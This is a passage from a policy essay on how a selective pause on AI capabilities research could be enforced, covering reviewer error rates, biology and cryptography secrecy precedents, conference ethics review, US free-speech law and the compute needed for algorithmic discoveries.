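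*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well models could judge experiments before getting any feedback. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, forecast whether each would succeed, and ranked them. Their forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate. Their rankings were less useful, because the experiment a model ranked first was not clearly better than the first one it had proposed.

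In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, human experts were better than AI models at recognizing which outcomes they could predict. Overall accuracy was similar, with experts predicting about 20% of the outcomes correctly and the models between 14% and 26%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least feasible to predict to about 80% on those they considered most feasible, while the models' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. If the same is true of AI research, a review panel should be allowed to say that it can't judge a project.

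### Dangerous research in biology

Reviewers in biology have already faced a decision like this. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in influenza research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

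The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should print them. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured publishing everything. At the end of March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published in full by June.

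The board had some good reasons to change its mind, so the reversal doesn't prove that it was deciding at random. The revised text, for instance, made it clearer that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. But a third of the members disagreed with the rest about one of the two papers, even though they had the complete papers, with results, and months to consider them.

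Reviewers can sometimes tell even less from a plan. In 2001, Australian researchers described trying to control mice, a farm pest, with a virus that would sterilise them. They added a gene for an immune signal to mousepox, and the altered virus killed mice that were normally resistant to it, including some they had vaccinated. Other virologists later argued that earlier experiments had made this predictable, though that was easier to argue once the result was known.

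In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which generally means experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered projects that reviewers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. Reviewers therefore had to make the same kind of forecast about a project's results that an AI panel would have to make.

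The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, halted 21 projects. An agency head could exempt a project that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and over the next three years NIH exempted 10 of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice, because ordinary mice don't catch it and drug developers needed a cheap animal for tests. A virus that infects mice better has gained a function, so the pause's wording covered this work, although the White House had been worried about something very different, a pandemic. Alignment researchers who deliberately train a deceptive model to study it could likewise find their work covered by a pause aimed at something else.

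The exemptions show that a rule based on expected effects covered a good deal of work that the government wanted to continue, and that such work can resume if somebody has the power to exempt it. NIH granted the exemptions because of need, so they don't show that it had misjudged nearly half of the projects.

NIH also tried using a threshold. In 2016 it decided that the pause did not cover a project by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan and planned to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH's condition was that the researchers stop and report if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which a hybrid made mice sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had described the result in 2018 and disputed that the threshold applied to those measurements.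 A similar rule for AI would need to specify, before a project began, the test, the comparison model and the reporting deadline.

A reviewer's verdict can depend on what a project is compared with. In 2022, researchers at Boston University gave the original COVID-19 virus the spike protein of the milder Omicron variant. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while the original virus killed 100% and Omicron killed none. The university pointed out that the hybrid was less deadly than the original virus, and critics pointed out that it was deadlier than Omicron. Someone reviewing an AI project would similarly have to choose whether to compare a new training method with the one the team used before or with the best method known.

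The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review of experiments likely to create more dangerous pandemic germs. NIH staff decided which proposals to refer to the review committee, which saw only a handful over the next several years. Critics suspected that the staff were missing relevant projects, which outsiders would find hard to check. An AI panel that saw only the plans others flagged would have the same weakness.

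The government has kept changing the boundary since then. It wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement was ready. His order counts research as dangerous if it could have "significant societal consequences" and produce any of seven kinds of result, such as helping a germ to resist treatment or infect new species. By July, NIH had suspended dozens of studies, some of them on tuberculosis, which several scientists said posed little danger. The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the new policy.

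Biologists can look for a fairly concrete danger, a germ that spreads easily and kills many people, whereas "general capabilities" is a vaguer target. But an AI laboratory can measure many effects in days by training a small model, without the infection risk of biological experiments. Such measurements help a panel that reviews work in progress more than one that has to decide from the plan alone.

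### How the errors add up

Even quite accurate reviewers would stop a lot of harmless work if restricted research is rare. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 papers, of which 5% are restricted, and suppose for now that the rule bans anything restricted. Reviewers catch 80% of the restricted papers and wrongly flag 10% of the others. They catch 400 restricted papers, miss 100 and wrongly stop 950 others, so only about 30% of the papers they stop are restricted.

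In general, if p is the proportion of papers that are restricted, s is the proportion of those that reviewers catch and f is the proportion of other papers that they wrongly flag, then

share of stopped papers that are restricted = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

| Restricted papers (p) | Caught (s) | Wrongly flagged (f) | Restricted papers missed | Other papers stopped | Share of stopped papers that are restricted |
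|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 25 | 950 | 33% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 250 | 950 | 21% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 100 | 95 | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 20 | 990 | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 400 | 800 | 67% |

Catching more of the restricted papers hardly changes the share of stopped papers that are restricted, because harmless papers are so much more common. Wrongly stopping 1% of harmless papers instead of 10% raises that share a lot, and so does reviewing a narrower group of papers. If researchers only had to submit work that used methods on a published list, restricted research might make up 20% of submissions instead of 5%, and two-thirds of the stopped papers would be restricted. The list would have to include the right methods.

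The conference data don't suggest that real panels would do much better than reviewers who catch 80% and wrongly flag 10%. Two independent panels with those error rates would agree about 20% beyond chance, which is between the 11% for ethics flags and the 35% for accepting papers. This comparison is rough because the measure also depends on how common the flagged papers are. Conference reviewers also raise many false alarms. NeurIPS (2022) reported that reviewers flagged 81 papers about datasets and benchmarks for ethics review, and the ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31 of them, or 38%.

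The counts give every restricted paper equal weight, but some papers are probably more important than others. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains came from two discoveries, a panel could catch 499 of the 500 restricted papers and still fail if the last one described the next such discovery. The error rates would also rise once companies learned what made a panel suspicious and wrote their plans to avoid it.

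### Appeals and a middle category

Appeals would correct many of the false alarms. If all 1,350 stopped papers went to a second panel with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first panel's, it would release 855 of the 950 papers that the first panel had wrongly stopped. It would also release 80 of the 400 restricted papers, raising the number missed from 100 to 180. A government would have to decide whether releasing the harmless papers was worth letting more restricted ones through.

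The appeal would have to go to different people. After the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers the two had disagreed on. The reviewers said the other committee had been right in only 7% of their responses. Even a new panel would not be fully independent, since it would read the same paper and might be misled by the same small experiment. If it released only half of the wrongly stopped papers, 475 would still be stopped.

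A quick check by one experienced official might remove the obvious mistakes with less effort. In 2021, reviewers at NAACL, a language-processing conference, flagged 8% of its main-track papers for ethics review, and the ethics chairs first removed the papers whose flags seemed spurious. An AI regulator could do the same before stopping anyone's work, and keep formal appeals for the remaining cases.

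The MIRI draft treaty's division of restricted research into banned and controlled projects could help more, because it gives reviewers something to do when they are unsure. They would ban only the clear cases and let the doubtful ones continue under monitoring. Suppose they are no better than before at telling restricted work from other work, but can now sort it by how confident they are. Under a standard statistical model of such judgements (two overlapping bell curves), they could produce roughly these results:

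| Decision | Restricted papers | Other papers | Share that are restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 200 | 95 | 68% |
| Controlled | 250 | 1,805 | 12% |
| Permitted | 50 | 7,600 | 0.7% |

The panel now wrongly stops 95 papers instead of 950, and 50 restricted papers get through without any review instead of 100. This improvement depends on reviewers knowing when they are unsure. The experts in *SciPredict* seemed to, but the models did not, so software that sorted plans by its own confidence could put many in the wrong category.

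This approach would place 2,055 projects under controls, of which 250 are actually restricted. Monitoring would have to find those 250 as their results came in. If tests during the work identified 80% of them, the authorities could stop another 200 and would miss 100 in total, the same number as under the simple ban. If the tests also raised false alarms about 5% of the other controlled projects, the authorities would stop about 90 more harmless projects, bringing the total number of harmless projects stopped to about 185.

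That is far better than 950, but the authorities would need about 200 inspectors who understood current research, assuming each could follow 10 projects closely. Many of the best candidates would be the researchers whose work the pause had just stopped. The teams behind the 200 restricted projects caught late would also keep whatever they had learned by then.

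## What conferences, journals and preprint servers could enforce

Reviewers who recognise a restricted result still need a way to keep it from spreading. One option is to work through venues, meaning the conferences, journals and preprint servers where researchers make their findings public. Besides NeurIPS, the main venues in machine learning include ICLR, another large conference, and arXiv, a preprint server where most papers first appear before peer review.

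Authors submit a paper after they have run the experiment, so a venue cannot stop the experiment. It can limit how many people learn of the result, and researchers who expect a refusal may decide not to start.

### Powers that venues already have

The bluntest measure is to refuse a whole subject. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, has a moratorium on technical AI research. This has little effect on authors because other servers take the same papers. arXiv's volunteer moderators can decline a paper or move it to another category. Its computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them.

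Venues can also ask authors to describe the harm their work might do, send worrying papers to ethics reviewers, or publish papers with some details left out. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery of an apparently new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, because the discoverers believed that no antitoxin worked against it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin was effective.

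In AI, delays have mostly come from developers. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, but by August two researchers from Brown University had trained and released a copy about the size of the full model.

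Any check has to happen before a paper goes online. arXiv treats a posted paper as part of the permanent record and considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to submit it. Even if arXiv deleted a paper, other people would have copies.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to state how their work might help or harm society. The organisers warned in the call for papers that they could reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, as quoted in the online post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that a poor impact statement was not enough for rejection. Papers that reviewers flagged went to a pool of ethics advisers if their technical reviews were strong.

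The next year, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, and ethics reviewers read every flagged paper, including those likely to be rejected on technical grounds. The chairs called the process "educational, not prohibitive" and said they did not want to police submissions.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged or referred | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 referred to advisers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
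| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 flagged | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditions |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | Not reported |

The figures for 2022 differ because the organisers' report that year counted 500 flagged papers, while NeurIPS (2023) later gave 474. All eight papers given conditions in 2021 eventually appeared. The organisers rejected the ninth because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. A separate track for datasets also rejected one paper that year, partly for ethical reasons. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, put conditions on 28 papers in 2021 and rejected none.

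In the first two years, the main NeurIPS programme rejected five of nearly 18,600 papers on ethical grounds. A selective pause would require organisers to block far more. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If 5% of them contained restricted research, the organisers would have to block about 1,080 papers in one year.

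The ethics reviewers were also looking for other problems, in categories that include privacy, discrimination, copyright and the treatment of people who label data. The category closest to capabilities research covers inappropriate applications and impact, and reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers under it in 2023. A paper on a more efficient optimiser would not obviously fit any category.

Staffing would also be hard. At NeurIPS in 2021, two ethics reviewers read each flagged paper, and each reviewer had four or five papers to read. At that rate, checking every 2025 submission for capability gains would take about 9,600 specialists, compared with the 396 ethics reviewers the conference had in 2023.

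The organisers could use software to narrow the search. In 2021 they ran keyword searches late in the process and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that the ordinary reviewers had not flagged. A search for "optimiser" or "pre-training efficiency" would find many capability papers at first, but authors who wanted to avoid the check would soon choose other words. Reviewers would also need to explain their flags. The NeurIPS ethics chairs reported that in 2022 reviewers flagged more than 112 main-track papers without giving a reason, so the ethics reviewers had to guess what the problem was.

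### Rules that venues enforce more strictly

Venues have been much firmer about papers written by machines. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, had a rule limiting AI-written text, and its chairs ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector. NeurIPS reported that 273 received the maximum score, meaning Pangram found AI-generated text in every part of the paper. After further checks, the chairs decided to reject 178 papers (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence that people had done substantial work on another 123 (NeurIPS, 2026).

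ICLR (2026) rejected papers that cited nonexistent works. At least three people examined each of these papers before the chairs rejected it, and authors could appeal. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv now suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. In February 2026, arXiv also began requiring an English version of every paper, although Physics Today (2026) reports that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments, a record for the server.

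So a venue can reject almost a fifth of its submissions and can keep an unpopular rule. But the evidence for these offences is in the paper itself. Anyone can show in a few minutes that a reference is false, whereas judging the effect of a new training method may require experiments that nobody has run. Most researchers also agree that inventing references is wrong, while many regard a more efficient training method as an achievement.

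### The dispute over sanctioned institutions

In March 2026 NeurIPS announced a restriction based on who had written a paper. Its handbook, published on 23 March, said the conference could not accept submissions from people or organisations on a US sanctions list, or from anyone it reasonably believed to be affiliated with them. The handbook linked to a government database that also covered many other restrictions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that this effectively excluded companies such as Huawei and SenseTime.

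Chinese institutions were in a strong position to object. The previous year, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional body, urged Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and to refuse to work for it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* that the CCF also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned.

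On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, stopped taking applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026. CAST also said it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects (*Statement*, 2026).

NeurIPS (2026) apologised the same day, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It corrected the link, which The Transmitter says now leads to a list of sanctioned people and companies. The organisers dropped the wider restriction after four days but kept the part they believe American law requires.

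This case only partly tests whether a venue can keep a restrictive rule. The organisers called the wider restriction a mistake, so they had no reason to defend it. The restriction also excluded scientists because of their employer, which many people would find more objectionable than excluding papers on a dangerous subject. If China and the United States had agreed on a selective pause, the Chinese bodies that led this boycott might support a rule enforcing it.

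The dispute shows how much a conference depends on goodwill. NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers in 2025, and it could not easily replace a large group that refused to serve. Despite the apology, CAST kept its sanctions, and a Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit.

It is unclear how many stayed away, and such threats do not always work. The CCF had earlier downgraded IJCAI, another AI conference, but Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that this did not reduce Chinese submissions in 2026.

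Something similar happened in 2019, after the United States restricted trade with Huawei. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of technical journals, barred employees of Huawei and 68 affiliates from reviewing unpublished papers, according to Synced's *NeurIPS Paper Reviews Released, Controversies Resurface*. It lifted the ban within two weeks, after officials clarified the law.

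In both cases the venue scaled back its restrictions to what it thought the law required. A legal duty that applies to every venue is easier to enforce, because authors cannot punish one conference by moving to another and the organisers can blame the government. A venue that restricted capabilities research on its own would have neither advantage.

### Uranium papers from 1940

American physicists withheld uranium research from publication for several years, and at first no law required it. An earlier attempt had failed in 1939. Early that year Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues not to publish findings on the neutrons that uranium atoms release when they split, since these might sustain an explosive chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published its measurements in *Nature*, after which other physicists saw little point in keeping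 quiet.

In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, tried again through the journals. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, set up a committee under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart, and Breit led its panel on uranium. The panel also included the Nobel laureate Harold Urey and the future laureate Eugene Wigner. Editors who were unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the rest of the panel. If they advised against publication, the journal held the paper and recorded the date it had arrived, so the author could still claim priority later.

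The *Physical Review* still printed one important result in June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of element 93, now called neptunium. British scientists protested, because the discovery pointed the way to element 94, plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Other papers were delayed. Louis Turner of Princeton wrote in May 1940 that the common form of uranium might be turned into such a fuel, and Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted work on plutonium itself in early 1941, but the *Physical Review* did not publish either until 1946.

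In his official history of the bomb project, which the government released in August 1945, Henry Smyth called the arrangement very successful but gave no total for the papers withheld. He wrote that the committee soon received almost no papers, because most physicists had gone into war work. From 1942 the Army controlled uranium research through secret laboratories and security clearances, so the journals had little left to withhold. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made secrecy a legal requirement.

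Gregory Breit, who persuaded journals to withhold fission papers in 1940, had several advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Few laboratories could do fission research, a handful of journals published it, and most of the physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The government soon employed them, so withholding their papers did not end their careers.

The halt in publication was also a clue that secret research was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

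### Cryptography papers in the 1980s

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, tried voluntary review in worse conditions. By the late 1970s university researchers had invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE that publishing such work might break export law. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after a public outcry.

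Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an agreement with the universities. In 1981, a study group organised by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, proposed that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask an author to change a paper or not publish it, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent, arguing that restraints were unnecessary and would damage research.

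Published figures are incomplete, but the agency seems to have reviewed a few hundred papers at most during the 1980s and objected to only a handful, so authors who cooperated gave up little. Review was voluntary, and journals did not require it for publication.

The scheme could fail easily, as it did in 1989. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but outside reviewers already had a copy. One of them passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

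Nobody formally ended the arrangement, but it lost its purpose as the field grew, because researchers in Israel and Europe had no obligation to the agency and banks needed strong encryption. During the 1990s the government relied instead on export controls on software, which led to the court cases on whether code is speech.

AI research looks more like cryptography research than uranium research. It has large commercial uses and thousands of authors in many countries, who disagree about the danger. Voluntary review might persuade some authors to remove a sensitive detail, but one reviewer who disagreed could make a paper public, as in Merkle's case.

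Withheld papers would be harder to keep secret now that conferences collect submissions in one database. During the reviews for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a weakness in OpenReview, the system that handles submissions, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. A database of withheld capability papers would attract more determined thieves.

### What American law allows

A private conference can refuse any paper it likes, because the First Amendment's protection of speech limits only the government. The First Amendment does apply if officials force the conference to refuse. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme in which a state commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles with hints of prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held unanimously that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing speech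 on the government's behalf. A regulator could therefore advise arXiv about a paper but could not threaten it.

A law requiring venues to refuse papers would have to overcome the courts' hostility to prior restraint. Neither of the two encryption cases often cited against such a law established that it would fail.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding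 appeal ruling.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said the government may regulate what code does, under a less demanding test than the one for censoring opinions. It returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it.

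A pause law might therefore restrict working training code more easily than a paper explaining the method in words and equations. But capable engineers or an AI system could often rebuild the code from the paper.

The "born secret" rule is the strongest statute in the government's favour, and the *Progressive* case is its best-known test in court. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though its author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together without access to secret documents. The judge thought publication could cause grave, direct and irreparable harm. The order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November.

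The case shows that a judge may block a technical publication, at least temporarily, if the danger seems great enough. But it gives governments little reassurance, because the secret came out anyway and no higher court endorsed the order. Lawyers would struggle to make the same argument against publishing a method that saves 5% of training compute, because the harm would come from many such methods combined.

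*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 as another precedent for checking papers before publication. The act lets the government forbid inventors to disclose inventions described in their patent applications. But it applies only to people who seek patents, and an AI developer can publish a method or keep it as a trade secret without applying for a patent.

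Current export rules would not help much either. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, exclude published information and manuscripts sent to editors and reviewers in the hope of publication. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily share and have not agreed to restrict for reasons of secrecy or national security. A researcher who agreed to a security review that could block publication might lose this second exclusion, and then need a licence to discuss controlled technology with a foreign student in the same laboratory. Officials wrote these exclusions and could change them, but a court would then have to consider the constitutional question.

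Conditions attached to money or employment are legally safer, but they also have limits. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's contractual promise to submit his writing for review. In 1991, a federal court in Washington struck down a clause that let the NIH block Stanford University from publishing preliminary findings from contract research on artificial hearts. The government could probably require review from people who accept access to its secrets, but it would have more trouble imposing review on every university that accepts a grant.

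### How far a publication rule would slow capabilities

Much of the most advanced work never reaches a venue. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and the computation, data and methods used to train it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers that it considered strategic. Scher guesses that someone who relied on open research might be several months behind the leading companies.

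Other developers publish a lot. DeepSeek has described its training methods in detail. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that ideas from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had changed practice across the industry. A publication rule would therefore cut off contributions from the more open developers while the secretive ones continued their research.

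A simple calculation gives a sense of the effect if research itself continued. Suppose training methods improve threefold each year, and a developer gets a share q of that improvement (measured in logarithms) from other people's published work. A publication rule holds back a share b of the published gains, but the developer rediscovers or otherwise obtains a share r of what the rule held back. The yearly gain is then

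3^(1 − q × b × (1 − r))

The table assumes that the rule holds back 80% of published gains.

| Gains from others' publications (q) | Withheld gains obtained anyway (r) | Yearly gain | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No rule | 3.0× | 2.1 years |
| 25% | 50% | 2.7× | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 2.4× | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 0% | 1.9× | 3.5 years |
| 75% | 25% | 1.8× | 3.8 years |

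Nobody has measured these shares. A leading company probably resembles the second or third row, since it has its own methods and enough researchers to rediscover many of those it misses. A university or a small company depends more on papers and would resemble the last row. On these assumptions, a publication rule alone would delay a tenfold gain in the efficiency of methods by between a few months and two years. The rule would do more alongside a research ban, because a secret project that could no longer read new papers would have to make its own discoveries.

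An 80% success rate is also optimistic, because researchers can publish refused papers in many other places. ICLR rejected the paper on Mamba, the state space model, in early 2024. By then it had been on arXiv for weeks and other researchers were building on it. Google's researchers posted the transformer paper about six months before they presented it at NeurIPS. A rule for conferences would not have stopped either idea from spreading.

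If arXiv refused a paper too, its authors could put it on a personal website or in a code repository. Scher acknowledges that developers would have to stop doing high-risk work in public repositories. Researchers could also publish abroad. Authors based in China wrote 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a publisher in New York, published in 2025. Since the NeurIPS dispute, CAST and other Chinese bodies have been discussing how to make domestic AI conferences more competitive. A rule that covered only American venues would speed up this move toward separate venues. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

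Refusing papers can also make a ban harder to enforce. Scher notes that some people who ignored a ban might publish their results, perhaps for ideological reasons, and that inspectors could learn from those publications. The International Atomic Energy Agency already studies scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. A venue could pass suspicious submissions to the authorities, but authors who knew this would stop submitting such papers.

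### What alignment researchers would lose

Alignment researchers depend on publication more than the leading capability teams do because they are spread across many small groups at universities, charities and companies. A company's capabilities researchers can share a method with hundreds of colleagues without publishing it.

Review would slow this exchange even if the reviewers approved everything. Suppose a typical alignment project takes nine months and each depends on the one before, so that thirteen fit into ten years. If researchers had to wait three months for clearance after each project, only ten would fit. An authority could reduce the loss by letting approved researchers read papers under review, but outsiders and new students would still have to wait.

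Besides causing delays, a rule that keeps details out of papers could stop outsiders from checking a claim that a training method prevents deception. A government might then end the pause because of a safety technique that did not work. Companies would also find it easier to present a favourable result and cite the rule as their reason for not explaining it.

Venue rules would have little effect on some alignment work because it is published elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers published the discovery of induction heads on their own website, and others post to online forums. A conference rule would miss such work, whether it was harmless or useful for capabilities, while a legal duty to submit every paper for review would cover it along with thousands of other papers.

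One reasonable compromise is to review only papers that contain a new method for training general models and let other alignment work appear at once. The drawback is that findings like induction heads would also be published without review. For papers that are reviewed, letting authors publish if the authority has not objected by a set deadline would protect them from an official who does nothing.

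### Rules that change what researchers want to do

Some supporters of publication and funding rules accept that the rules wouldn't stop all the research they target. They argue that the rules mainly affect norms, because researchers choose subjects that can earn them publications, grants and jobs. If the main venues refused papers on more efficient pre-training, a doctoral student would have a reason to study something else, and after some years fewer people would know how to make pre-training more efficient.

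NeurIPS offers some evidence for this. Its 2022 ethics chairs reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started internal reviews, citing the conference's process as one reason. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of dataset papers that reviewers flagged fell from 25% to 11%, even though submissions more than doubled. The organisers interpreted this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But reviewers may have become less inclined to flag papers, and neither figure shows that anyone abandoned a harmful project.

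The Chinese response to the sanctions rule is better evidence that career incentives work quickly. CAST withdrew funding and recognition but did not forbid anyone to attend NeurIPS. Within weeks, researchers were telling The Wire China that a paper there might damage their prospects. A government could use the same incentive to discourage capabilities research in universities.

Publication rules would have less effect on companies, which reward their staff for better models whether or not they publish. Companies also pay for most frontier research, so funding rules would barely affect them. Norms can still matter if enough employees come to think the work is wrong, because their skills are rare and they can leave.

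Biology suggests both the value and the limits of such norms. In 1974 leading American biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. But Soviet scientists continued such experiments while the Soviet weapons programme was growing. The American biologists had also asked for a short delay in work whose risks they took seriously. Many AI researchers do not yet see better training methods as dangerous, so if a venue refused their papers without first persuading them of the danger, they would publish elsewhere.

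## Checking laboratories and unpublished work

A publication rule doesn't cover methods that a company develops and keeps to itself. To enforce a research ban on that work, inspectors would have to monitor it as it happened, by checking the researchers, their chips, their code and notes, and the models they produce. Large groups of chips are the easiest of these to find, so a ban would be much easier to enforce if discovering a new method required many chips.

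### The chips behind a discovery

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models on which they were based. He found the paper that introduced each innovation, added up the computation used in its experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. He estimated that about half of the innovations each needed no more than 8 H100s, and that about half each needed no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

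The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on one machine with eight chips that are now obsolete. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do them all in 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. An inspector might notice a project like that by counting chips but would overlook it by counting FLOP.

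Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training methods and anything closed companies have kept secret. They also give every innovation equal weight, regardless of how much it saved. But researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully, so they could need less computation than they reported.

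Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, the total used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and across the dataset the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. If this growth continued until 2028, a typical discovery would take about 1,000 H100s, over 60 times the largest cluster that the MIRI treaty leaves unmonitored. But researchers may have used more chips because they had more, in which case a pause would end the trend.

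Someone who finds a method in a small experiment must still learn whether it works in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on computing power would hinder discovery because valuable methods may look unremarkable at small scale. One of their examples is a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. The researchers had relied on models that were too small, and the rule favoured model size too much. Following it wasted little computation at the sizes they had tested. With the training budgets of 2023, it would have wasted nearly three-quarters of the computation, according to Gundlach and colleagues' figures.

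The transformer is a less convincing example. In their experiments, it was already far more efficient than the LSTM at the easier target, so a small team would have known it had found something important. The 2023 compute budget in their calculation is also modest, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about 24 days, although the treaty would require approval for the run. Frontier developers now use thousands of times as much. The need for scale would therefore help inspectors most when a method shows its value only in runs far too large for a small cluster.

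*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large runs but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. During a pause, a cap would give them reason to look for methods suited to small runs, as Barnett also expects.

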